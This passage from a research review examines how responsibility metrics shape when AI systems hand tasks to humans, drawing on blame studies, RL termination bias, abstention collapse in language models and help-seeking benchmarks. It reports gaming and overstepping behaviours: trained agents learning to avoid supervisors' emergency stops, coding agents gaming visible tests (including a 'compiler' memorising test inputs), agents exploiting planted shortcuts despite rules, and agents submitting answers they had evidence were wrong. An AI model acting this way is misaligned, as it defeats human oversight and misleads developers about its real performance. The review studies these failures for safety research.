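*With great power, comes great responsibility* (Steffel, 2016), her own account of the hotel research, reports that people generally preferred to delegate to an expert. But when every option was unappealing, they delegated to anybody who could take the responsibility, even a co-worker with no relevant knowledge. They delegated less if they would remain officially responsible for the result, and an outcome-following metric puts an AI system in roughly that position. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status because they expected to be blamed anyway.

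A later experiment gives the numbers for a similar comparison. Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, asked people to rank ten foreign films and then imagine that only two were available to rent. Some had an easy choice, between their fourth and tenth favourites. Others had a difficult one, between their fourth and fifth. A friend offered to choose for them, and had seen either both films or neither. Here is how many people let the friend choose:

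| | Easy choice | Difficult choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend had seen both films | 57% | 79% |
| Friend had seen neither film | 30% | 54% |

This resembles the earlier test, which held p fixed and varied q. People were much more willing to rely on the friend who knew the films, unlike an agent following the in-control rule.

But difficulty raised delegation by about the same amount whichever friend was offering (22 and 24 points). Steffel and Williams conclude that people pass on difficult choices to avoid responsibility, not to get better advice. Another explanation is that someone who likes two films almost equally has little to lose by letting anyone pick. Their case is stronger in a similar experiment with ice cream, where they measured how people expected to feel. Expecting to regret the choice predicted delegation directly, but expecting to be disappointed by the result did not.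 This is a correlation between survey answers, so it is suggestive at best.

People who delegate a choice still expect to bear some responsibility for the outcome. In a pilot study, participants imagined ending up with an ice cream they disliked. They rated their own responsibility at 5.91 out of 7 if they had picked the flavour and 4.52 if they had let the server pick. Their rating of the server's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27, so they held themselves more responsible than the server even when the server had chosen. A metric that assigns each failure to whoever was in control would have attributed this one entirely to the server.

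### How observers divide blame between a person and a machine

Observers' blame matters to an AI developer because it partly determines f. If customers and courts blame the driver for a crash that follows a handoff, the company that built the system bears less of the cost.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a short story about a crash in a partially automated car. The car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. He fails to, and the car crashes. In one version the driver had been paying full attention. In the others he was distracted, briefly or for longer, either because he chose to do something else or because his mind wandered.

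On a 100-point scale, participants held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash (that q was high), but this had no detectable effect on how much they blamed him. They also blamed him about equally whether he had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream. Because the car handed over control in every version, the study can't show how much of the blame came from the handoff itself.

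*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied who acted last. In one condition, an AI system told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack into banks. Other conditions reversed the roles. Participants put more of the blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. This fits the Zurich results and suggests that observers tend to blame whoever made the final choice, whether human or machine.

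When nobody can tell whether a person or an AI system made a mistake, the person seems to get more of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. Participants gave the human employee between 7 and 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that employee. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less freedom to choose. They didn't preregister the studies, and all four used bank loans, so it would be good to see the result repeated in another setting.

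By contrast, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. The findings may be compatible, because Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving with a human driving, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI teammate with one who had a human teammate. A handoff is more like the second case, because both parties contribute to the outcome.

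People also can't count on a machine to take the blame for them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged an unfair division of money to be less socially appropriate if a machine made it on someone's behalf than if a human made it. The study examined delegation from a person to an AI system, the reverse of a handoff, and measured disapproval of the act but not who participants thought should be punished for it.

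If an AI system can't be held liable, any blame people put on it has to fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company running the system, its user and the system itself, and 36% of them gave the system some of it. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system wasn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on how one calculates the shift, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user, so the company clearly didn't absorb all of it.

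The person asked to take over may also have a reason to avoid control. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, point out that the driver of a Level 3 car isn't considered fully responsible until the deadline for taking over has passed, so he might wait and leave himself less time to react. In their surveys, 88.2% of people said they would take over if the car was about to sacrifice them to save pedestrians, but only 59.4% said they would if it was about to sacrifice the pedestrians. That comparison varies who is in danger, not who is liable, so it leaves open whether fear of liability delays drivers.

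## Training experiments: what agents learn when stopping ends the penalties

An agent in reinforcement learning can learn to give up a task without any notion of blame, simply because the penalties stop when the episode (one run of a task) ends. Researchers call this tendency to end episodes early "termination bias".

### When the end of an episode is worth zero

The bias comes from how training software represents the end of a task. According to *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, designers typically represent the end as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it earns zero reward.

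This affects what the agent learns through its estimates of future reward. In a common method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves that estimate towards a target. *ReBound* (2026), which is about training agents to drive, gives the target as

y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The indicator c is 1 if the step causes a collision and 0 otherwise. A collision removes the second term, so the agent's estimate covers only what happens up to the first crash.

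Losing all future rewards is bad for the agent if they would have been positive, but good if they would have been negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car loses 1 point for every second it spends on the road, and its destination is 50 seconds away. If it crashes, it loses 10 points but the per-second penalty ends. The car would lose about 50 points by driving to its destination and about 10 by crashing immediately, so it learns to crash.

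*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. It should keep alternating in the version where every reward is +1, and end the episode in the version where every reward is −1.

They used it to test algorithms that learn from demonstrations and have to infer the reward, which they can easily get wrong. The tests included three implementations of the same algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Two of them prolonged episodes, so they matched the expert when rewards were positive and did worse than random when rewards were negative. The third ended episodes early and had the opposite problem.

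Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that an agent can learn to finish a task just because finishing ends its penalties. GAIL trains a classifier to estimate D, the probability that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. Some versions give the agent a reward of −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and others give it log D, which is never positive. With log D, each extra step adds a penalty, so the agent learns to finish quickly. In one test, Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, which removed all information about the expert from the reward. In simple grid worlds where an episode ended only at the goal, the agent still learned to reach the goal, so someone looking only at its success rate would have thought it had learned from the expert.

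Jena and colleagues describe a correction that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed in 2018. The 2018 algorithm learns a reward for the final state instead of assuming that it is zero, but it doesn't distinguish between different endings. Jena and colleagues tried it on tasks that could end in success or failure, such as crossing a room where touching either the goal or lava ended the episode. The algorithm settled on poor policies in these tasks.

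Under an in-control metric, a handoff also ends the episode. Every reward is a penalty, the penalties stop when the human takes over, and the algorithm treats whatever happens next as worth zero. That zero was an oversight in GAIL, but it is part of the definition of an in-control metric. Learning a single value for all handoffs wouldn't be enough to fix this, because handing off to an alert driver and to a dozing driver both end the car's episode but have very different consequences.

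An agent can also earn more reward by ending an attempt if that lets it start again. An agent playing the Atari game Road Runner learned to die on purpose so that it could replay a level and collect the points again.

### Agents that learn to avoid being stopped

All those results date from 2020 or earlier, and a standard remedy now exists. *Gymnasium* separates termination, where nothing more can happen, from truncation, where time runs out on a task that could have continued. After a truncation, the algorithm still counts the estimated value of the next state.

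In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned agents under a simulated supervisor who pressed an emergency stop when an agent behaved unacceptably. In one test, with a simulated moon lander, they attached no penalty to being stopped, so fine-tuning should have left the lander's policy unchanged. But because they marked each stop as a termination, the lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed.

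This is termination bias with the sign reversed. A stopped lander lost the value of everything it could have done later, so it did whatever it could to avoid being stopped. Pronovost and colleagues fixed the problem by treating each stop as a truncation.

Even when penalties are counted correctly, an agent may learn to avoid the supervisor instead of doing the task. In one experiment, the supervisor intervened only if the lander descended too fast near the ground. An existing method that trains the agent only to avoid interventions taught it to stay away from the ground. The method succeeded in 62% of tests when the supervisor reacted immediately, but in 1% when the supervisor reacted 32 steps late. Also training the agent to stay close to its original policy, which already contained some information about the task, raised success to 99% in both cases. An intervention differs from a handoff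 because the human starts it, but a system that loses points whenever a person takes over, for any reason, could learn the same avoidance.

### A language model that stops answering

The closest test with a language model concerns abstention, so it applies to handoffs only by analogy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a scoring rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the chance of error, the expected score for answering is

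m = (1 − p) − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p

The best policy is to answer whenever m is positive, which is Chow's rule again. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer if its chance of error is below 18%. Che and colleagues prove that training can instead produce a model that refuses nearly everything.

Their explanation starts with how the model decides. It computes a number v from the question and answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so a very negative v means it almost never answers. Training changes v in whichever direction raises the score. It usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, called a KL penalty, which pulls v back towards its original value v₀. If β is the strength of that penalty, the combined push on v is

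σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor in front multiplies both the reward's push and the pull back to the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.008 at 0.8% of the time, and 0.00002 at 0.002%. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal from either source to start again.

That explains why a model would get stuck. It would stop answering even the questions it gets right, where m is positive, because the same parameters determine whether it answers each question. If the hard questions push those parameters towards abstaining, the model will abstain on the easy questions too.

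For example, suppose λ is 4.5, half the questions are easy (p = 0.05) and half are hard (p = 0.6). The expected reward is about +0.7 for answering an easy question and −2.3 for answering a hard one. A model that answers everything averages about −0.8, one that answers nothing averages 0, and one that answers only the easy questions averages about +0.4. Training that makes the model more reluctant to answer easy and hard questions alike raises the average from −0.8 to 0. A developer watching the reward would see it improve steadily until the model stopped answering.

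Che and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on trivia questions. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could measure exactly how likely it was to answer. They tracked 500 questions from outside the training set that the model was good at. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so forgetting doesn't explain the drop.

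Control runs give good evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. Che and colleagues removed that signal and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random seeds. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout all three runs. At the end of training, the size of the reward gradient was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control model. The gradient pulling the collapsed model back to the original model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

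A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, and its answer probability then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median probability recovered to 1.0, but the mean was 0.65, so the model was still unlikely to answer many of the questions. Che and colleagues ran this test only once, and their theory predicts that the time to recovery varies enormously, so it is hard to say how common such recoveries are.

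### Would a system that hands off collapse too?

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must score worse on average than answering nothing, the same part of the model must decide whether to answer each question, and the model must be able to abstain during training. The researchers built their training mixture to meet the first condition, and a different mixture might not meet it.

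An in-control metric would often meet this condition without being designed to. If the metric only counts failures, handing everything off is the best policy, so an agent that learns to do so isn't a failure of training. If the metric also penalizes each handoff, the condition holds when the average risk of failure is above k/L, which was 2% in the example of the three drivers. Suppose a car has a 0.1% risk of failing on nine stretches of road in ten and a 30% risk on the tenth. Its average risk is about 3.1%, which is above the threshold. Under the in-control rule, the car would hand off only the dangerous stretch, but training could push it towards handing off the safe ones as well.

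The other two conditions also seem likely to hold, since most driving systems would use one network for all roads and a handoff is an action. However, applying the result to driving is still a guess, because the proof relies on a particular kind of bounded network output, and the experiments used one family of language models with a forced choice on the first token.

Che and colleagues also found that the training algorithm can change the effect of the penalty the designer chose. A popular algorithm called GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one response in the group is an answer and the rest are abstentions. The answer's normalised reward is then √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty λ. A penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect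 as a penalty of 1, and the model learns to answer any question it has more than a 50% chance of getting right. A designer who adjusts a penalty to discourage bad handoffs should check that the change still has an effect after normalisation.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and a confidence c accompanies each answer. The developers choose a threshold only when they deploy the model, and withhold answers whose confidence falls below it. During training the score is

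α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. There is no longer a probability of answering that can shrink to zero and take the training signal with it.

The weight α has to be greater than 1 so that the model can't score higher by getting questions wrong on purpose. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time and reports 0.3, the Brier part averages 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. If it deliberately gets the question wrong every time and reports 0, the Brier part is 1. With α = 2, the value they used, the honest attempt averages 2 × 0.3 + 0.79 = 1.39 in total, while the deliberate failure still scores 1.

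In three runs with the small model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. In these experiments, a simple classifier measured the model's confidence from its internal state, so it is unclear how well the method would work if the model stated its confidence in words.

A car could train this way in a simulator, where it can keep driving through every dangerous situation and crash without real-world harm. That would give a good estimate of p and avoid the collapse. But a threshold on p alone is the in-control rule, so the designers would still need a separate estimate of q.

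### The abstention trap, and why TruthRL seems to avoid it

Other teams have had similar trouble while trying to stop language models from making things up. *TruthRL*, a 2025 method, scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *KARL* that a fixed reward like this often drives models into an "abstention trap", in which they rapidly abstain more, often until they abstain on every question.

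Gao and colleagues attribute the shift toward abstention to the way GRPO compares responses within a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups abstaining always earns an above-average reward, regardless of the question, so the model learns to abstain before it has found many right answers. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Che and colleagues emphasize the parameters that questions share more, but the two explanations are compatible, and in both the learning signal disappears once abstention dominates.

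Gao and colleagues' own method, KARL, checks whether any response in the group was right. If one was, abstaining costs a point, and if none was, abstaining earns a point. In an early stage of training, part of the data also uses a plain reward for right answers, so that the model first learns what it can do. Here are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The last column applies the TruthRL scoring to each row:

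| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The model trained on TruthRL's reward was more cautious than was optimal for that reward. It scored lower on the reward than the model trained with KARL, and a policy that answered more questions would have scored higher. The caution was more extreme with Qwen2.5-7B, which abstained on 83.0% of questions after training on TruthRL's reward and got 11.9% right, down from 23.0% before training.

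*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the reward for abstaining on harder questions. The reward equals the share of attempts in the group that were wrong minus the share that were right, so it runs from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *TIAR* applies the adjustment after GRPO's normalisation, because a higher reward for abstaining would otherwise raise the group's average and reduce the credit for right answers.

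The gains from this adjustment are small. TIAR beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and each result comes from a single training run. Performance collapsed with a weaker version of the adjustment but not with a stronger one or with none, which suggests that results vary a lot from run to run.

Pan and colleagues credit TruthRL with fewer false answers and greater truthfulness, and it didn't collapse in their own tests. Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory, because TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so GRPO does no harm by turning every penalty into 1. TruthRL's training questions may also have been easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points on average. That seems plausible, since the same reward worked tolerably on Pan and colleagues' training questions and badly on Gao and colleagues'. This difference also means that a developer can't tell from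 the scoring rule alone whether a model will become too cautious.

KARL and TIAR both penalize abstaining when the model could have answered correctly itself. A score for handoffs could do the same by checking how often the AI succeeds on similar cases when it keeps control. But neither method has to account for whether someone else would do better, because in question answering the model has no one to hand the question to.

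### An agent that gets the user to do the repairs

In one experiment, an agent did learn to leave more of its work to a simulated person. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained a customer-service agent on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In these tasks, a customer has a problem with their phone service. The agent can use the company's tools and can also ask the customer to check or change things on their phone. A second language model, GPT-4o, played the customer.

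The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, received a reward that depended on the outcome of the whole conversation. As training went on, it increasingly guided the customer through repairs and used its own tools less. After about 60 steps, most of its successes were cases the customer could fix, and it still did badly on cases that needed the company's tools.

The reward was an outcome-following metric, so the agent also lost it if the customer botched the repair. The agent therefore had nothing to gain by shifting blame, although its behavior looks like strategic deference. Zou and colleagues' explanation is that guiding the customer was the easiest way to make progress early on, and the agent then had little chance to learn anything else. The agent also stayed in the conversation, so it handed over only some steps of the task.

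The result is still a reason for caution about outcome-following metrics. The reward didn't include the customer's time, so k was zero. GPT-4o, which played the customer, is probably more patient and better at following instructions than many real customers, so q was low in training. An agent that learned to rely on such a customer could do worse with real ones.

Relying on the customer wasn't good for the agent's score in the long run. Zou and colleagues changed the training algorithm to give more credit to steps where the agent used its own tools productively. Average reward over the same 70 steps rose from 0.20 to 0.50, and the agent asked the customer to do less. So an agent may hand over too much work because it learned badly, and a developer can't conclude from this behaviour alone that the metric rewards handing work over.

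### Three ways for a metric to reach an agent

In all of these experiments the metric was the reward, so training changed the agent's behaviour directly. A metric can also influence which version of a system developers keep, or appear in the agent's instructions.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about choosing between versions, though the versions were programs written by AI agents, not trained models. The agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests that checked features separately, but not tests that checked the same features in combination. Nearly every program did well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones.

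One search strategy always kept the program with the best visible score so far. With OpenAI's Codex agent, this strategy produced the largest gap between visible and hidden scores. With another agent, OpenCode, a different strategy did. So choosing by a flawed score can make the flaw worse, but doesn't always. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning exploitation of a flaw in the score. That label seems too strong, because a weak model may fail the hidden tests when it can't make the features work together, and stronger models did have smaller gaps. Some cases are much clearer examples of reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

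Choosing among finished systems is also limited by what those systems already do. A company comparing twenty driving systems can pick one that hands off conveniently only if at least one of the twenty already does. Training with reward doesn't have this limit, because it can keep strengthening a behaviour that began as a rare accident.

The prompt route requires no training on the metric. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) told seven AI agents to get the best score they could on small prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so the agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning a pattern that would hold for new users. This shortcut raised the public score but failed on a hidden test of new users.

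The agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 76.1% of its runs. Kimi K2.5 did so least often, in 20.8%, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among those that did, its rate was 46.8%. The task also made a large difference. Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs when they could look up users, but in 16.3% when the data contained no real pattern and the honest response was to say so.

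Half the runs included a rule against this kind of shortcut, but the rate at which agents exploited shortcuts fell only from 60.2% without the rule to 54.0% with it. This weakens the objection that the agents were doing what they were told because the instructions asked for a high score. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the fall, dropping from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the agents showed no significant change. In most of the runs that exploited a shortcut, the agents had also named the shortcut or questioned their own method, so ignorance doesn't explain the behavior. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

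The results make it plausible that an agent would exploit an in-control metric if its instructions described one. But none of these tasks gave the agent anyone to hand over to, and predicting a failure and handing over in time is harder than looking up an answer in a table.

### The missing experiment

A search of preprints posted since the start of 2025 found no experiment that trained an agent to hand control to a human under an in-control metric. The search was narrow, so such a study may exist. Several recent papers come close, but each lacks an essential part.

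*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) has the most similar reward. A language model can stop partway through its reasoning and fall back on either refusing or deferring to something else. Stopping earns a fixed reward, which stands for the value of the fallback. That is reasonable if the fallback is equally good on every question. With a human as the fallback, the fixed reward would teach the model to ignore differences in q, just as an in-control metric does.

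Shaikh has since tested part of the escalation theory by letting a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters hand over to one with 7 billion partway through an answer. The results confirmed two of Shaikh's three preregistered predictions. Escalating during the answer did better than checking the finished answer with the same resources, and the small model's estimate of its own success became more informative as the answer progressed. However, the small model handed over to a stronger model rather than a human, and the method counts the receiver's mistakes.

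Some agents learn from examples when to involve a person, without any score for handoffs. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting training runs for an agent that operates a phone, including some in which the agent reaches a setting it can't undo and asks the user before going on. A model that imitates such runs has no direct incentive to protect its record, though later reinforcement learning could give it one.

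Research on learning to defer includes fallible humans, but it counts their errors in the loss. Most of it also assumes that a person's reliability never changes. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop that assumption because people get tired. Their system uses the expert's recent performance to adjust which cases it passes on, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. An agent trained on an in-control metric would have no reason to use that history, even if it received it.

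Computing requirements probably haven't prevented the experiment, since Pronovost and colleagues ran each of their moon-lander experiments on a single graphics card in several hours at most. Someone could replace the supervisor's stop button with a handoff action, add a simulated pilot whose skill varies, and train a separate lander on each metric.

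## How released language models decide to hand a task back

Tests from 2026 give little sign that released language models pass work to people when that improves their score, absent training on an in-control metric. This is mainly because many models barely respond to the score when they decide whether to get help. Most of these tests used a simulated helper or another model, so they show how a model decides to hand over work but not how real people cope afterwards.

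### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave models multiple-choice questions and let them either answer or consult an expert, whose answer then replaced their own. A right answer earned 1 point from either source and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting cost a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting, and the prompt stated both costs along with the expert's accuracy. If z is the model's chance of being right, a is the expert's accuracy and k is the total cost, consulting gives the higher expected score when

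a − k > z

Since z is 1 − p and a is 1 − q, this is the harm rule from the theory section with L = 1. The score counts the expert's mistakes, so a model that maximised it would make only warranted handoffs.

The main experiment used seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with up to 32 billion parameters. Each answered 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fee and waiting charge. You and colleagues estimated z separately, from a prompt that didn't mention the expert. Here is how the models' behaviour compares with what the score called for:

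| Terms in the prompt | Best response | What the seven models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, no costs | consult 42 to 72 points more often | between 4.3 points less and 5.6 points more |
| Waiting charge rises from 0 to 0.1 | consult 10 to 16 points less often | between 0.6 points less and 14.4 points more |
| Waiting charge is 1.5 | never consult | consulted in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials |

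Interpreting the last row doesn't require an estimate of confidence. With a waiting charge of 1.5 points, a right answer from the expert earns at most −0.5, while the model's own wrong answer earns 0. Yet six of the seven models consulted the expert more often with this charge than with no charge.

The first row shows the test proposed in the theory section, which holds p fixed and varies q. The expert's quality barely affected how often the models consulted it, which is also true of an agent following the in-control rule. But that agent would respond to the penalty for a handoff, and the models did not. All seven consulted more often on questions they were less sure about. Wording also affected their choices. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of the models consult more, by up to 23 percentage points.

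Weak arithmetic explains part of this. All seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when the prompt gave both accuracies and the cost, they chose the higher-scoring action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, and always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When the prompt gave the two expected scores, they chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. Weak arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because in the question-answering task, stating the expected score for consulting didn't stop the models from consulting more when the first cost appeared.

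Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the problem. You et al. switched off the models' reasoning mode, so each model had to choose immediately. They also left out models that almost never or almost always consulted when a fairly good expert was free. Their wider comparison of 46 models from nine developers gave more mixed results. With the waiting charge at 1.5, too high for help to be worthwhile, 28 of the models still clearly consulted on more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those on more than half. Ignoring the charge is therefore common, but some models do stop consulting.

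### Stating what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would find a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose between acting on it and escalating to a human. The prompt included a hint of known accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By varying the hint, they estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time:

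| Model | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint were always right. The prompts in this part gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is a mistake. But a company that switches models could unintentionally change how much work reaches its staff, and a model's size doesn't predict whether that amount will rise or fall.

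DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. This is how often each model made the right choice by that standard:

| | Costs not stated | Costs stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
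| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs made almost no difference to Qwen's behavior until it could reason about them. This suggests that the models in the experiment by You and colleagues would have followed the score more closely with reasoning switched on. Newer models may also follow it more closely, since developers now build most leading models to reason.

This setup treats the human's preference as the correct answer, so a model that escalated to a careless loan officer would incur only the penalty for escalating. The test therefore can't detect when a model hands a task to a human who does worse than the model.

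### Agents that guess instead of asking

When coding agents lack information that only a person has, they mostly guess. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information missing. A task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could question a simulated human, which supplied a missing fact only if the agent asked about it specifically. The agent then continued the task itself, so asking is a smaller step than handing the task back.

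Many of the gaps show up only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but asked about only 11% when it had just the task description.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, penalises both silence and pestering. If P is the share of questions that hit a gap and R is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, then

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

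Suppose an agent asks fifty questions and resolves four gaps out of five. R is 80%, but P is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The results below count a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database tasks solved, nothing missing | Solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks solved, nothing missing | Solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
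| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

Most of the models asked too few questions. The two GPT models averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although a typical task had about four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them addressed a gap. Claude asked more than enough questions on the programming tasks, but most of them didn't address a gap.

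An agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task, and asking didn't count against the number of tasks solved. So a model trying to solve as many tasks as possible should have asked more. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Claude, with the human available, had pursued the wrong goal or invented something. In eight of them, Claude submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. An agent that defers strategically would have handed the task back when it saw that evidence.

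Models can also ask for help too often. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, count help as valuable only if it materially improves the model's output. In four applications, including medical diagnosis and maths, they compared Gemini-2.5-Flash deciding for itself with a separate controller that estimates whether help would be valuable. The controller called for help far less often, and it missed valuable help no more often than Gemini did.

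Newer models are much better at finding the gaps. On Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT 6 Astra with 65.3. Among the ten models that Trinh and colleagues compared, GPT-5.5 had the best results for both kinds of task combined, with 29% of tasks solved and an Ask-F1 of 53%.

This evidence counts against strategic deference as a default habit of language models, at least those released before mid-2026. A model must notice its score before it can protect it, and these models often kept tasks they should have asked about or requested help that could only lower their score. The evidence is much weaker for a model that does notice its score. You and colleagues used a fallible expert but counted the expert's mistakes in the score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left the human's mistakes out of the score but assumed a human who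 makes none. A test for strategic deference needs both a fallible human and a score that ignores that human's mistakes.

### Fine-tuning teaches the rule it rewards

Handoff behaviour is easy to change. You et al. fine-tuned three of their models to consult when consulting raised the expected score. Regret, the points lost by not making the better choice, fell by between 59% and 87% on new questions.

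Some of that improvement didn't require the models to understand the terms. In a control run, You and colleagues shuffled the costs and accuracies shown in the prompts so that they no longer matched the correct choices. Regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for the same model after proper training. A model could achieve this just by consulting less often. When the researchers charged for answering instead of consulting, regret fell in SmolLM3-3B, which had the proper training, but rose in the control run, as one would expect if the control model had learned only a general reluctance to ask.

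Training also made the models less consistent. You et al. compared sets of three situations in which consulting had the same expected score. The share of sets in which a model's three choices differed rose from 5–10% to 11–31%. A model that ignored the terms entirely would make the same choice in all three situations, so this increase is less worrying than it sounds.

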